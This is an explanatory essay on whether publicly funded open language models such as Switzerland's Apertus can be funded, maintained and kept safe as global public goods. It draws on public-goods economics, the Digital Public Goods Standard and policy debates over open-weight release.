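# Can publicly funded open AI models be kept safe and maintained as global public goods?

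## What a public good is and what an open model needs after release

Governments and public universities have begun to pay for large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from huge collections of text and use them to write new text. Some publish the finished model for anyone to download, change and run. The clearest case is Apertus, which two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released on 2 September 2025. Its technical lead, Imanol Schlag, described it as "built for the public good" in the announcement by Swisscom (2025), the Swiss telecommunications company that was among the first to run it.

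A downloaded model keeps running without maintenance, but it does not stay safe. Medical guidelines change after training ends, users find ways to make the model produce harmful text, and the software that runs it changes. Someone has to keep the model up to date for as long as people depend on it, but a free download brings in no paying customer to fund that work.

In the Global Digital Compact, which the UN's Summit of the Future adopted in 2024, states committed to "develop, disseminate and maintain" safe and secure open AI models by 2030, along with open software, data and standards. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University study for the Asian Development Bank, treats this as the main international commitment in the field. Research grants usually have an end date, which suits developing and disseminating a model but not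 maintaining it, since that work is ongoing.

OLMo and EuroLLM are similar projects to Apertus. OLMo is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit that also publishes the training data and code. EuroLLM was built by a group of European universities and companies with European Union support, and covers all 24 official EU languages. These projects are only a few years old, so evidence on long-term maintenance has to come from public health software, where two open-source systems have been maintained for about two decades. Health ministries in more than 90 countries use DHIS2, from the University of Oslo, to collect and analyse figures from clinics. OpenMRS stores individual patients' medical records and is used mainly in low- and middle-income countries.

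### Public goods and free-riding

Economists define a public good by two properties. It is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that keeping people from using it is impossible or too expensive. Paul Samuelson expressed the first property mathematically in 1954. If X is the total amount of a private good such as bread, and x₁, x₂ and so on are the amounts each person eats, then X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, so more for one person leaves less for the others. With a public good, each person consumes the whole amount, so xᵢ = X for everyone. Later writers added the second property. A good can have both properties, only one or neither, which gives four kinds of good.

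| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Private good: food | Common-pool good: fish stocks |
| Non-rival | Club good: a streaming service | Public good: street lighting |

The political scientists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, whose version of this table most people use, stressed that both properties come in degrees. A public good is global when its benefits cross borders and generations. Examples given by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* are a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war.

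The core of an AI model is a file of weights, the learned numbers that determine what it writes. The file is almost perfectly non-rival, since a ministry in Malawi can copy it without leaving any less for a newspaper in Basel. Once the file is on the internet under an open licence, it is also non-excludable, because its makers have no practical way to recall the copies.

Running the file takes computers, and a computer busy with one person's question cannot answer another's. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, class language models as "quasi-public goods" for a different reason, which is that one model can serve millions of people at almost no extra cost, but its owner can restrict access to it. They account for crowding by giving each model a congestion point q*, the load it can serve before users interfere with one another, and measure non-rivalry as q*/(q* + Q), where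 Q is the number of users. The value is close to 1 with few users, falls to one half when users equal capacity, and approaches zero as users multiply. This measure fits a hosted service better than a file. On data from 2022 to 2024, they score Meta's Llama at 1.00 and Alibaba's Qwen at 0.30 for non-rivalry, although anyone can copy the weights of either, because their proxies are limits on hosted access and counts of users.

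Apertus is available both as weights, which are free to all, and as a hosted service. People without suitable machines have to use the model on someone else's. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* lists Amazon Web Services, AI Singapore and the national computing centres of Switzerland and Australia among the partners that supply machines for its public service. The Swiss centre is also starting a service for its own users and, through them, Swiss academics. In the table's terms, that service is a club good built on a public good, the weights.

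The labour that keeps a model safe is scarce, like the computers. An engineer who spends March correcting the model's advice on drug doses cannot spend that month on other work. But once the corrected weights are published, they are as free to use as the old ones. Users can therefore benefit from the work and leave others to pay for it, which economists call free-riding.

Suppose a fix costs 100,000 francs to write and test, and would save each of the 90 health ministries that run the model 2,000 francs. Together they would gain 180,000 francs, so the fix is worth making. But any ministry that pays for it alone loses 98,000. Each does best to wait for another to pay, and if they all wait, nobody writes the fix. Samuelson's rule is to supply a public good until the last unit costs as much as all users together gain from it. A user who decides alone stops much earlier, when the next unit would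 cost more than that user gains. Blomquist and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI safety in general, arguing that the developer bears the cost of a safety measure but captures only part of the benefit.

Free-riding does not always prevent a public good from being supplied. Blomquist and colleagues recall Mancur Olson's "privileged group", in which some members gain enough from a good to pay for it whether or not others contribute. Switzerland may be such a member. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* reports that the Canton of Ticino already uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents in-house. Switzerland also has four national languages, so it has its own reasons to want a model that handles them. These benefits would explain why Apertus exists, but they are weaker grounds for expecting Switzerland to keep paying to correct faults that appear only in Amharic.

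### When one good effort is enough, and when it is not

How much damage free-riding does depends on how separate contributions combine. In a 1983 paper, *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two alternatives to the usual assumption that contributions add up. In the weakest-link case, the landowners of a low circular island each build the sea wall along their own plot. Water comes in at the lowest stretch, so everyone's protection equals the smallest contribution. In the best-shot case, several missile batteries fire at one incoming warhead, and only the most accurate shot matters.

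If three contributors make efforts of 8, 5 and 1, the first rule (the sum) yields 14 units of the good, the weakest-link rule yields 1 (the minimum), and the best-shot rule yields 8 (the maximum). Under the weakest-link rule, a landowner who neglects the wall floods his own house along with the others, so he has less to gain from shirking, and the usual problem is an owner too poor to build. Under the best-shot rule, every effort but the largest is wasted, so people have good reason to leave the job to someone else, and the shortfall tends to grow with the size of the group.

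Writing a safety fix is a best-shot good, meaning that the result depends on the best single attempt and not on the sum of all attempts. One competent team with access to the training materials can write the fix for everyone, and a single funder could in principle cover the cost. Installing the fix everywhere is closer to a weakest-link good, because it depends on what the least equipped clinic or ministry manages to do. More money for the central team does little for a clinic or ministry that has no technician.

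Updating copies of an open model is only partly like maintaining Hirshleifer's sea wall. A gap in the wall floods the whole island, but a hospital with an outdated copy mostly endangers its own patients. The weakest-link rule applies fully only where one bad copy harms outsiders, for instance by revealing personal details of people who never used it. Hirshleifer's islanders also all want to stay dry, whereas someone who keeps an old copy of a model because it still helps with fraud does not want the fix, and help with installing it will not change that.

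The people who write fixes for open software often do not know where it is installed. Governments can adopt it without asking permission. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, an international body that certifies and promotes such software, found in November 2026 that adopters often do not report back to the makers. Its researchers had to combine desk research, the makers' knowledge and independent checks to trace 18 products. They found 244 active deployments in 103 countries, nearly 40 per cent of them still pilots or under construction. These are national-scale systems run by public authorities, so they should be about the easiest kind to find, whereas a model on a laptop in a district office is much harder to trace.

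### What a model consists of, and how open it can be

A model consists of an architecture (the plan of its layers and their connections), weights (the numbers that fill in that plan), and the code needed to load both and produce an answer. To turn a model into a system people can use, somebody has to add an interface and usually much more, such as standing instructions, input and output filters, a store of documents to consult, and rules about who may log in.

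The organisation that builds a product on an open model is often not the one that trained it. Current AI, which grew out of the 2025 Paris AI summit and is raising 2.5 billion dollars over five years for public alternatives to commercial AI, built the chatbot Alpha Chat on the Swiss model Apertus in seven weeks with outside contributors, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. The Basel news outlet Bajour uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. If Alpha Chat gives a dangerous answer, the fault may lie in the Apertus weights or in what Current AI built around them, and only the Swiss team can correct the weights for all users at once. Tracing faults like this will be common because, as Stinckwich and colleagues observe, the harms of AI arise largely where people deploy it and much less at release.

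How much of a model outsiders can repair depends on what its makers published. The OSAI Index grades models' openness item by item, covering things such as data documentation, software packages and licences, and a model can do well on some items and badly on others. For upkeep, four rough degrees of openness are enough.

| Degree of openness | What the maker provides | What an outside team can do about a fault |
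|---|---|---|
| Hosted only | Access through a website or programming interface | Report it, or filter the answers |
| Open-weight | The weights and the means to run them | Also fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on new examples |
| Fully open | Also the training data (or the means to rebuild it), code and recipe | Also look for the cause in the data, or retrain, given enough computing |
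| Fully open with openly licensed data | The same, with all the data free to reuse | Also republish a corrected data set |

Apertus belongs at least in the third row. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, its makers trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 1,000 languages, with 40 per cent of the data in languages other than English. They published the data sets, recipes, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. If a fault arose during training, another team can restart from a checkpoint saved before it and avoid paying for the whole run again. The Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use.

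People disagree about what counts as "open source" AI. The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the accepted definition for software since the 1990s, published one for AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system. Developers must release the weights, the code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but they need not release all the data. This definition is pass or fail, whereas the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts models into classes. Its top class, Open Science, includes the training data.

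### The work that remains after release

Upkeep of a published model comes down to five jobs.

- Correcting behaviour. Users or testers find that the model gives unsafe medical advice, say, or insults a minority. Ordinary software has a faulty line that a programmer can find and change. In a model the behaviour is spread over billions of numbers, so the maintainers usually collect examples of better answers and fine-tune on them, or add a filter outside the model. Fine-tuning can disturb behaviour that nobody meant to touch.
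- Refreshing knowledge. The weights contain nothing from after the end of training. Apertus as first released did not look things up on the internet, as USI's *Apertus* (2025), from the university in Lugano, explains. If a health ministry changes its malaria treatment guideline, the model goes on repeating the old one until someone retrains it or the surrounding system supplies the new text with each question.
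- Answering deletion requests. European and Swiss law give people some rights to have personal data erased. A data set has rows to delete, but a set of weights does not, and a name in the training text may leave traces that no one can locate. Maintainers can remove the person from the data before the next training run and meanwhile block the name in the model's output. Copies already downloaded stay as they are.
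- Testing again. Each correction calls for a repeat of the earlier tests, because the cure for one fault may cause another. The same goes for each derivative, a changed copy of the model. The Swiss team has itself released Apertus Mini, 16 compact models for weaker hardware. It made them by distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) and quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits). A safety result for the big model does not automatically carry over to any of the 16.
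- Keeping the running software compatible. A model depends on inference software, the program that loads the weights and calculates the answers, and this depends in turn on drivers and chips. All of them change, and some turn out to have security holes. If nobody adapts the model to new versions, its users must either stay on old, insecure ones or give it up.

The central team can do most of the work on the first three jobs once for everyone, so those jobs follow the best-shot rule. Whoever runs each deployment has to do much of the work on the last two. A team in Lausanne cannot easily tell whether a corrected model still behaves well in Chichewa, on a clinic's own hardware and with the clinic's own instructions.

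EPFL says the Swiss team will update Apertus regularly "over the coming years". Apertus 1.5 builds on feedback from the first release and adds image and audio input. New versions are a form of maintenance, but they help only users who switch to them.

### The Digital Public Goods Standard

The term "digital public good" is narrower than the economists' "public good". It means open software, data, content or AI systems that meet the standard of the Digital Public Goods Alliance. Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and the Indian think tank iSPIRT set up the Alliance in 2019, after a UN panel called for shared digital tools to speed up progress toward the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030.

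The standard has nine indicators. A product must be relevant to those goals, carry an approved open licence and have a clearly documented owner. It must work without closed components, or with open substitutes for them. It needs adequate documentation and a way to get non-personal data in and out. Its design must comply with privacy and other laws, follow open standards and good practice, and "do no harm". None of the nine covers funding or how long the owner will maintain the product.

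The Alliance opened the standard to AI systems in May 2025. Mirón Torres (2025), in *AI systems as digital public goods*, lists what applicants must publish: the data for training, validation and testing under open data licences, the code for every stage, and the architecture and weights on open terms. They must also describe the model's intended uses and known weaknesses, say where the data came from, and show how they tested for bias, misuse and security problems and what they did about the results. These requirements mostly cover the parts of a model, even though the standard refers to "systems". The Alliance's data requirements go further than its own advisers' recommendations. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Community of Practice Recommendations for Assessing AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* relied on a draft of the Open Source Initiative's definition, which did not strictly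 require opening the complete training set.

Some of the revised text applies after release. Makers must have ways to monitor the system, take user feedback, review problems and update the model, according to Taneja, Stabilito and Illavarasan (2026) in *How the DPG Standard and the Universal DPI Safeguards Framework*, a joint article from the Alliance and two UN bodies. Recognition also lapses after a year unless the product passes a new assessment, so a maker who abandons a model should eventually lose the label. Losing the label does not correct the copies that users have already installed. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Digital Public Goods Standard* also explicitly limits review to the design of the core product and excludes local implementations, where much of the testing and all of the installation must happen.

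The United Nations University study by Stinckwich and colleagues is inconsistent about how many AI systems meet the standard. Its executive summary says "very few" do in practice, while the foreword by Tshilidzi Marwala, the university's rector, says "not a single AI system" has formal recognition. The most likely explanation is timing, since the main text describes a small number of applications under tentative review in late 2025. In July 2026, the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* contained three AI systems among 243 digital public goods, a little over one per cent. By November the registry had grown to 259 digital public goods, according to the Alliance's *Unlocking the potential of open-source to drive real-world impact*, which does not count AI systems separately.

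The data rule explains much of the scarcity. The makers of a general language model can publish how they collected its training text from the web, but they cannot put other people's web pages under an open licence. Gimpel and Taneja (2026), both of the Alliance's secretariat, expect the rule to be easier to meet for smaller models built for a single task. Models trained on patient records face a harder obstacle, because publishing the records would break the same standard's privacy rules.

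Stinckwich and colleagues would loosen the rule by allowing controlled access to sensitive data and using the Model Openness Framework to describe how open a system is, without setting a pass mark. Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026), in *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, reply on behalf of the Alliance that a system either is a digital public good or is not, and that without open training data the other indicators lose much of their meaning. Maintenance provides a solid argument for the strict rule, because if the original makers lose their funding, a successor needs the data to rebuild the model rather than just patch it. But the rule causes problems in health, where the data are most sensitive and the need for shared tools is large. Gimpel and Mirón Torres accept that some useful systems fail the test for this reason. The Alliance was reviewing the clause in June 2026.

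## Four answers to the question

The dispute over training data is part of a wider disagreement about whether publicly funded open models can be kept safe. Some researchers think they can, if public institutions run models as they run roads and libraries. Others would accept them only if someone is responsible for each model throughout its life. Sceptics of open release argue that publishing a model's weights means giving up the ability to keep it safe, whoever funds it. A more practical objection is that governments would do better to adapt and test models that others have built.

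These positions overlap. Joshua Tan, a co-founder of the research group Metagov, led both the main paper in favour of public infrastructure and the policy brief that critics of national models can most easily quote.

### Running models as public infrastructure

Open-source software thrives partly because a contributor with an ordinary laptop can download a program, find a fault, fix it and send the fix back. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, argue that this does not work for large AI models, because every stage of a model's lifecycle takes computing power and labour that volunteers do not have.

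Pretraining, the initial training on general text, occupies thousands of processors for weeks or months. Post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, depends on human ratings and records of real conversations, which companies mostly keep to themselves. Inference, or running the finished model, requires processors for as long as people use it. By comparison, hosting a software library costs almost nothing. Tan and colleagues liken open models to a free library so large that readers must hire a guide to find a book. The books are a public good, but in practice only people who can pay the guide can read them.

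Safety work faces the same shortage. Tan and colleagues accept that open models are often less safe than closed ones. Many are research products that nobody prepared for daily use, and volunteer groups cannot keep up monitoring and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults) year after year. Companies have the money but can withdraw it. Meta can revoke its licence for the Llama models, Llama 4 will reportedly be the last of the series, and Alibaba ended free access to its coding tool Qwen Code in April 2026.

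That leaves public bodies, for which the paper sets out four principles. Public money should cover data, post-training, deployment and inference as well as pretraining. Researchers, civic groups and communities outside the big companies should be able to build on competitive models. Institutions that answer to the public, such as national laboratories, universities, utilities and non-profits, should host and maintain the models. Private companies should commit to openness, safety and community control, and be required to by law if necessary. The third principle matters most for safety after release because it specifies who should host and maintain the models.

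A project can be public in some respects and private in others. Felix Sieker, Alek Tarkowski and colleagues set out a scale from private to public in a 2025 white paper on public AI for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They look at a system's attributes (whether people can reach it and inspect it), its functions (whether it serves public goals) and who controls it. Llama is fairly accessible, since anyone who accepts the licence can download it, but Meta alone decides whether there will be another version. Apertus is public in all three respects. Of the three, control matters for upkeep because whoever controls a model decides whether its faults get fixed.

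Tan and colleagues back their claim about capital with download figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In late January 2026, Llama 3.1-8B had about 6 million downloads a month, Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, had 900,000, and one of the OLMo 3 models had 170,000. They stress one exception, LAION, a non-profit that trained image and audio models on public supercomputers. Its audio model CLAP reached 14 million downloads a month. But CLAP is far smaller than a leading language model, so it is better evidence that public computing can produce a popular model than that it can produce one at Llama's scale.

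The European record at larger scale is mixed. Several countries trained models for their own languages on public machines, which split the available computing power so that no project had enough to train a leading model. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions, now has more than 10 million hours of computing time on GPUs, the processors that train and run most models, across four public supercomputers. Tan and colleagues call the quality of its releases so far "unremarkable" compared with Qwen or DeepSeek.

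They take most seriously the objection that public technology projects have a long history of waste. Bureaucracies move slowly, struggle to attract talent and can end up serving the interests of the companies they deal with. They answer that public institutions also produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope, and that CERN and the European Research Council show how to resist capture. Governments also already spend heavily on AI, they argue, and could attach better terms to the same money. They add that public funding can go to existing non-profits, so governments need not run public AI themselves.

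GPS is the most useful of these precedents, because a government has had to keep it working every day for decades. The policy brief *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a less encouraging one, the European satellite navigation system Galileo, which ran late because of budget shortages and disagreements among EU members. Galileo does the same job as GPS, but several governments had to agree on its funding. Any AI model that several countries maintain together would face the same difficulty.

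### Keeping a steward for the model's whole life

Even when a model is well funded, it can be unclear who must act if it harms someone. In his foreword to the United Nations University study by Stinckwich and colleagues, Tshilidzi Marwala writes that "shared resources do not manage themselves." He expects governance, more than capability, to decide whether AI becomes a common good or one more advantage for a few.

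The study combines a literature review, 20 interviews, a survey with 37 respondents and an expert workshop. Participants came from universities, the UN system, companies and civil society, in richer and poorer countries. Thirty-seven survey responses across several sectors and regions are too few to compare groups, and opinions about governance cannot show whether an arrangement works. But the participants design, fund and depend on such systems, and the study is a good guide to what they think is missing.

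Its main conclusion on governance is that it is a process and not a one-time label. Suppose a Swiss university trains a model, a health ministry fine-tunes it on national treatment guidelines, a local company hosts it and a clinic uses it with patients. Each of the four can introduce a fault after the others have finished. A certificate for the university's release does not cover the ministry's fine-tuning, and the ministry's tests go out of date when the company changes the software. Every stage therefore needs continued monitoring, by different people at different stages. Stinckwich and colleagues call this layered and modular governance, with global and local bodies sharing the work.

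They turn this into recommendations for funders, governments and the Digital Public Goods Alliance. The most important one for safety is to require responsibility maps and redress mechanisms along the whole chain from developer to user. In the clinic example, the map might make the university answerable for the weights, the ministry for the medical content, the company for security and uptime, and the clinic for how staff act on the answers. Without it, each party can plausibly blame another. Redress mechanisms give a patient who receives harmful advice somewhere to complain and some prospect of a remedy.

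Other recommendations would continue the process after certification. Stinckwich and colleagues want the Digital Public Goods Standard to include an annex with a small set of compulsory indicators of public value and risk. They want funders and public buyers to base renewals on regular reports of outcomes as well as on the original designation. They also treat local capacity to evaluate and audit a model as a precondition for adopting it, which would stop a ministry from relying entirely on tests others ran in another language.

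Much of this is hard to enforce under an open licence. A ministry can fine-tune Apertus without signing a responsibility map or even telling the Swiss team. The precondition about audit capacity is hardest to meet for the countries with the fewest specialists, which may need the free model most.

One reply is that funders can enforce requirements where licences cannot. The Asian Development Bank, which paid for the study, finances government systems and could ask a borrower for a responsibility map before releasing a loan. A ministry could demand the same from its contractors. Such requirements would cover most official deployments in lower-income countries, where the stakes in health are high. They would not cover a small company or a fraudster who downloads the weights without seeking funding, so stewardship at best covers the part of a model's use that institutions can see.

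Stephanie Hung and Antonio Zaballos of the Asian Development Bank write in the study's foreword that making training data and weights fully open may bring risks of misuse. They treat this as a reason to adapt the standard, while others treat it as a reason not to release some models.

### Giving up control by releasing the weights

A company that hosts a model on its own computers can watch how people use it, close the accounts of those who abuse it, and fix a fault for all users at once. If a new version is worse, the company can restore the old one. A developer that publishes the weights loses these powers on the day of release.

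The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts for an international audience of policymakers, says that nobody can recall open-weight models after release, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use them outside monitored environments. The *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, says that thousands of model variants without safeguards already circulate. It warns the EU against applying arguments for open-source software directly to AI models, because software such as a word processor has no guardrails to remove.

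The properties that make a useful model a public good also apply to a dangerous one, since nobody can stop criminals from copying it. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern. One country's decision to publish a model may have consequences in any other.

The most detailed recent work comes from people who favour open release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), writing for Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models. They reviewed an existing set of safety procedures for advanced AI to find which ones depend on the developer keeping control. Many did, including identity checks on users, input and output filters, and the ability to withdraw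 a release.

Since those controls disappear, they argue, a developer has to judge an open model by the worst that a capable and well-funded group could make of it, and not by how it behaves as released. A level of ability that would be acceptable in a hosted model can therefore be too much in an open one. They weigh four things together:

- the settings in which people will run the model;
- who might cause harm with it, from ordinary users to organisations as well equipped as the developer;
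- what the model can do once its safeguards are gone;
- how well society can absorb the damage, for instance through strong cyber defences.

A release is too risky when the first three outweigh the fourth. This is a matter of judgement, and the answer can change as defences improve. The framework also allows for steps between publishing and withholding. Z.AI, for example, first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

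Tse and colleagues also describe how fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. For public models, this may be a more common danger than malicious use, because governments publish these models for ministries, hospitals and companies to adapt. Tse and colleagues add that many applications may rely on one base model and inherit its faults, and that a correction helps only those who choose to install it.

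Defenders of public models reply that most are too weak to add much danger. They judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do with other tools. If a stronger model is already free to download, someone planning an attack gains little from a weaker one. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the frontier and recommend only light measures, such as simplified evaluation, for those well below it. Apertus trails the leading open-weight models in programming and reasoning, so by that test it needs no elaborate restrictions.

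The reply depends on the gap lasting, or at least on others always releasing stronger models first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A public model that stayed two years behind the best would reach that level in 2027, the year the Swiss team plans to release Apertus 2.0. Stronger open models may well be available by then, which would keep the marginal risk low. But Tse and colleagues caution that small increases in risk from one release to the next can add up even when each looks acceptable.

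Filtering the training data offers more lasting protection. If developers remove hazardous material before training, the model never learns it, and later users have no such knowledge to recover. Tse and colleagues count this among the most durable defences. They cite experiments in which filtered models resisted harmful retraining far better than models patched after training, with no loss on unrelated tasks. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies with a question, and researchers do not yet know exactly which texts produce which abilities. Fully open projects have an advantage here because outsiders can search the published data for material the filter missed.

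Such outside inspection is one reply to the sceptics. Researchers can test an open model with the same tools an attacker would use, and can study its internal workings, which a hosted service rarely allows. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models also give defenders the same class of tools as attackers, whereas closed models would leave those tools with a few rich organisations. Hugging Face has an interest in this conclusion because its business is hosting open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI.

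In October 2026, Ibrahim (2026) applied this argument to Apertus in *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web – or empower its attackers*, an article for the public broadcaster's Swissinfo service. Ibrahim reported that open models like Apertus could help defend against faster and more autonomous cyberattacks, but that criminals could exploit the same abilities. Within six weeks, on 24 November, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced the country's first confirmed attacks carried out with the help of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. According to *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, the attackers had broken into the victims' systems in every case the NCSC knew of, and the victims included operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors.

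An attacker would have little reason to choose Apertus for such work. Damiano Binaghi is head of deep learning at Artificialy, a company in Ticino that builds on the model. He told Swissinfo (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, that it is still worse at acting as an agent than other open-weight models. This weakness also makes it less useful to defenders, so the model probably matters little to either side at present, though later versions could change that.

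The sceptics have a stronger case on ordinary errors than on deliberate misuse. Even if open models add little to the risk of cyberattack, a patient can still be harmed when a clinic runs an old copy that gives outdated advice on drug doses. Filtering would not prevent this, and an outside researcher who finds the fault cannot install the correction. A model well behind the frontier may even make more such mistakes.

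### Adapting other people's models instead

Public models lag behind the leading models, which makes them less dangerous but also harder to justify as a use of public money. Federico Magnolfi, who leads language processing at Artificialy, estimates that Apertus 1.0 was already about two years behind the best US models when it appeared. "Two years is enormous in a sector that advances every three months," he told Swissinfo. This is one practitioner's judgement, but his company sells services based on Apertus and has no obvious motive to understate its abilities. In benchmark results that the Apertus team itself published, the 70-billion-parameter model also does much worse than open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

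Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tried Apertus in a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city. Version 1.5 followed instructions better and was more likely to state that it lacked information. It still lagged on the measure Liip considers most important, which is whether the sources support every part of an answer. Liip had not used it in client projects.

In August 2025, shortly before Apertus came out, Tan, Jackson and colleagues complained about publicly funded models in general. National laboratories in Sweden, Singapore and Spain, as well as EU research consortia, had some of the world's most powerful computers, but they lacked product skills and risk capital, and copyright law made them cautious. Tan and colleagues wrote that the result was a scattering of models "not actually being used". They also compared the ways a middle-sized country can get advanced AI.

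| Route | Competitive with the best? | Creates public value? | Protects national control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access to private models | Yes | No, companies capture most of it | No |
| Use foreign open models | Cheap, but not the best | Yes | Partly, since production stays abroad |
| Back national companies | Some success with business customers | Some, without public accountability | Partly, since foreigners may buy them |
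| Fund a national laboratory | No, apart from some public-sector use | Yes | Yes |
| Fund a research consortium | No | Yes | Yes |

A critic of national models could use the table to argue for foreign open models. Using them creates public value at low cost, and a government might partly make up for having less national control by keeping its own copies and experts. The money saved on pretraining could fund work that foreign companies neglect, such as collecting text in local languages, testing models against national health guidelines and building the software around the model. Stinckwich and colleagues also want funders to support local-language and specialist training data as shared infrastructure, which would be useful whichever model a country chose.

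Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* puts the computing grants to the Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind Apertus, at ten million GPU-hours a year on the Alps supercomputer. Tan, Jackson and colleagues price 100,000 GPU-hours at roughly 150,000 dollars, so the Swiss grants would be worth about 15 million dollars a year, excluding salaries. They also estimate that ten people with 100,000 GPU-hours could build a first product on existing open models in three months, and that a leading frontier model costs 2 billion dollars to train. On these figures, Switzerland's yearly grants are about a hundred times the computing needed for that first product, but less than one per cent of the cost of training a leading frontier model. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, acknowledges that there is debate over how much public computing the project should receive.

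Some faults also lie outside the model, and a better model would not fix them. Liip's tool gave the wrong population for Zurich partly because the retrieval system, which picks documents for the model to consult, had not selected the newest source. Spending money on retrieval would have improved the answer with any model.

Apertus has found some users since the complaint about unused models. By September 2026 it had passed four million downloads, and Lavrovsky knew of at least 70 external deployments and more than a hundred derivatives. Four million downloads in a year is about 330,000 a month, roughly an eighteenth of Llama 3.1-8B's monthly rate in January. The deployments are better evidence of use, because a download may come from someone who tries the model once. Artificialy often prefers Apertus to other models for sensitive documents and for translation between Switzerland's national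 languages. Apertus is two years behind at mathematics, but that matters little to a migration office that needs to translate a letter from Italian into German without sending it abroad.

Dependence on foreign suppliers is the main argument against relying on adaptation alone. Chinese models dominate the open-weight field, according to the Centre for Future Generations, and the best-known American series may have ended. A company can stop publishing its models or change the licence for the next version. Governments already limit sales of advanced processors through export controls, and they could also forbid their companies to publish model weights or to support users in certain countries.

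In that event, the fact that released weights cannot be recalled, which worries the safety sceptics, would protect the adopters. A ministry that had downloaded the weights would still have a working model. But it would get no successor or corrections from the maker, and without the training data its engineers could only patch the old weights. A country that adapts foreign models therefore depends on others to maintain them, and has little say in how long they do so.

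Those who adapt existing models have their own reasons to want fully open ones. AI Singapore, which runs the SEA-LION project for Southeast Asian languages, chose Apertus as one of its bases because researchers could see what data had gone into it. MeditronFO, a clinical project at EPFL, also builds partly on Apertus. If every government adapted models and none built them, few fully open models would be left to choose from. But Leslie Teo of AI Singapore says that truly open projects have to do without some data, which lowers performance, so extra funding alone would probably not close the gap.

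Tan, Jackson and colleagues propose that middle-sized countries merge their work on public models into a Public AI Company rather than give up on such models. Their example is Airbus, which European governments created when their separate aircraft makers could not compete with Boeing. The partners would share pretraining and sell access through one service, while a national body in each country handled language, local data and hosting. The company would start with existing open models and perhaps four laboratories, and train its own models later.

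Such a merger would suit writing fixes, which is a best-shot good. But the proposal also calls for clear milestones and a plan to shut the company down if it does not grow. The shutdown plan protects taxpayers from an endless subsidy but could leave ministries with a model that nobody maintains.

### Factual questions behind the disagreement

The four positions rest partly on value judgments, such as how much a country should pay for independence, and partly on factual claims that can be tested against evidence from health software and the first open models.

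- Who does the work after release? Tan, Vincent and colleagues assume that neither volunteers nor companies will maintain large models reliably. If small paid teams and local groups have kept comparable software going for decades, the maintainer need not be a government, though it still needs a source of money.
- Do fixes arrive? The safety sceptics expect many copies to stay uncorrected. Their case weakens if most people use an open model through a few hosting services that update promptly, and strengthens if clinics and ministries run their own copies and leave them alone.
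- Can outsiders check a model? Defenders of open release count on inspection to make up for some of the lost control. That requires people with the time, computing and local knowledge to do it, as well as published data.
- Who answers for local versions? Stewardship depends on ministries and companies accepting responsibility for what they change. Adapting foreign models raises the same issue more sharply, because the original maker may be a company abroad with no duty to the people affected.
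- Does upkeep survive a loss of funding? Public infrastructure is only as durable as the budget behind it. A foreign company's open model can lose its maintainer just as suddenly, so what matters is which of the two has the better record and whether a successor can take over.
- Who will pay, and can anyone oblige them to? Every position except outright refusal to release needs steady money, and so has to deal with free-riding. Voluntary grants may be enough for a small team, but testing and correcting local versions in dozens of countries would cost more.

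## Who maintains health software and open models

### DHIS2: a central team and local groups

The University of Oslo, local groups and health ministries share the work of maintaining DHIS2. The university's HISP Centre employs the core team, which writes the software and publishes new versions. HISP stands for Health Information Systems Programme, a project that began in South Africa in the 1990s. The centre also coordinates 23 local HISP groups in Africa, Asia, the Middle East and Latin America, which help ministries set up their systems and train the staff who run them.

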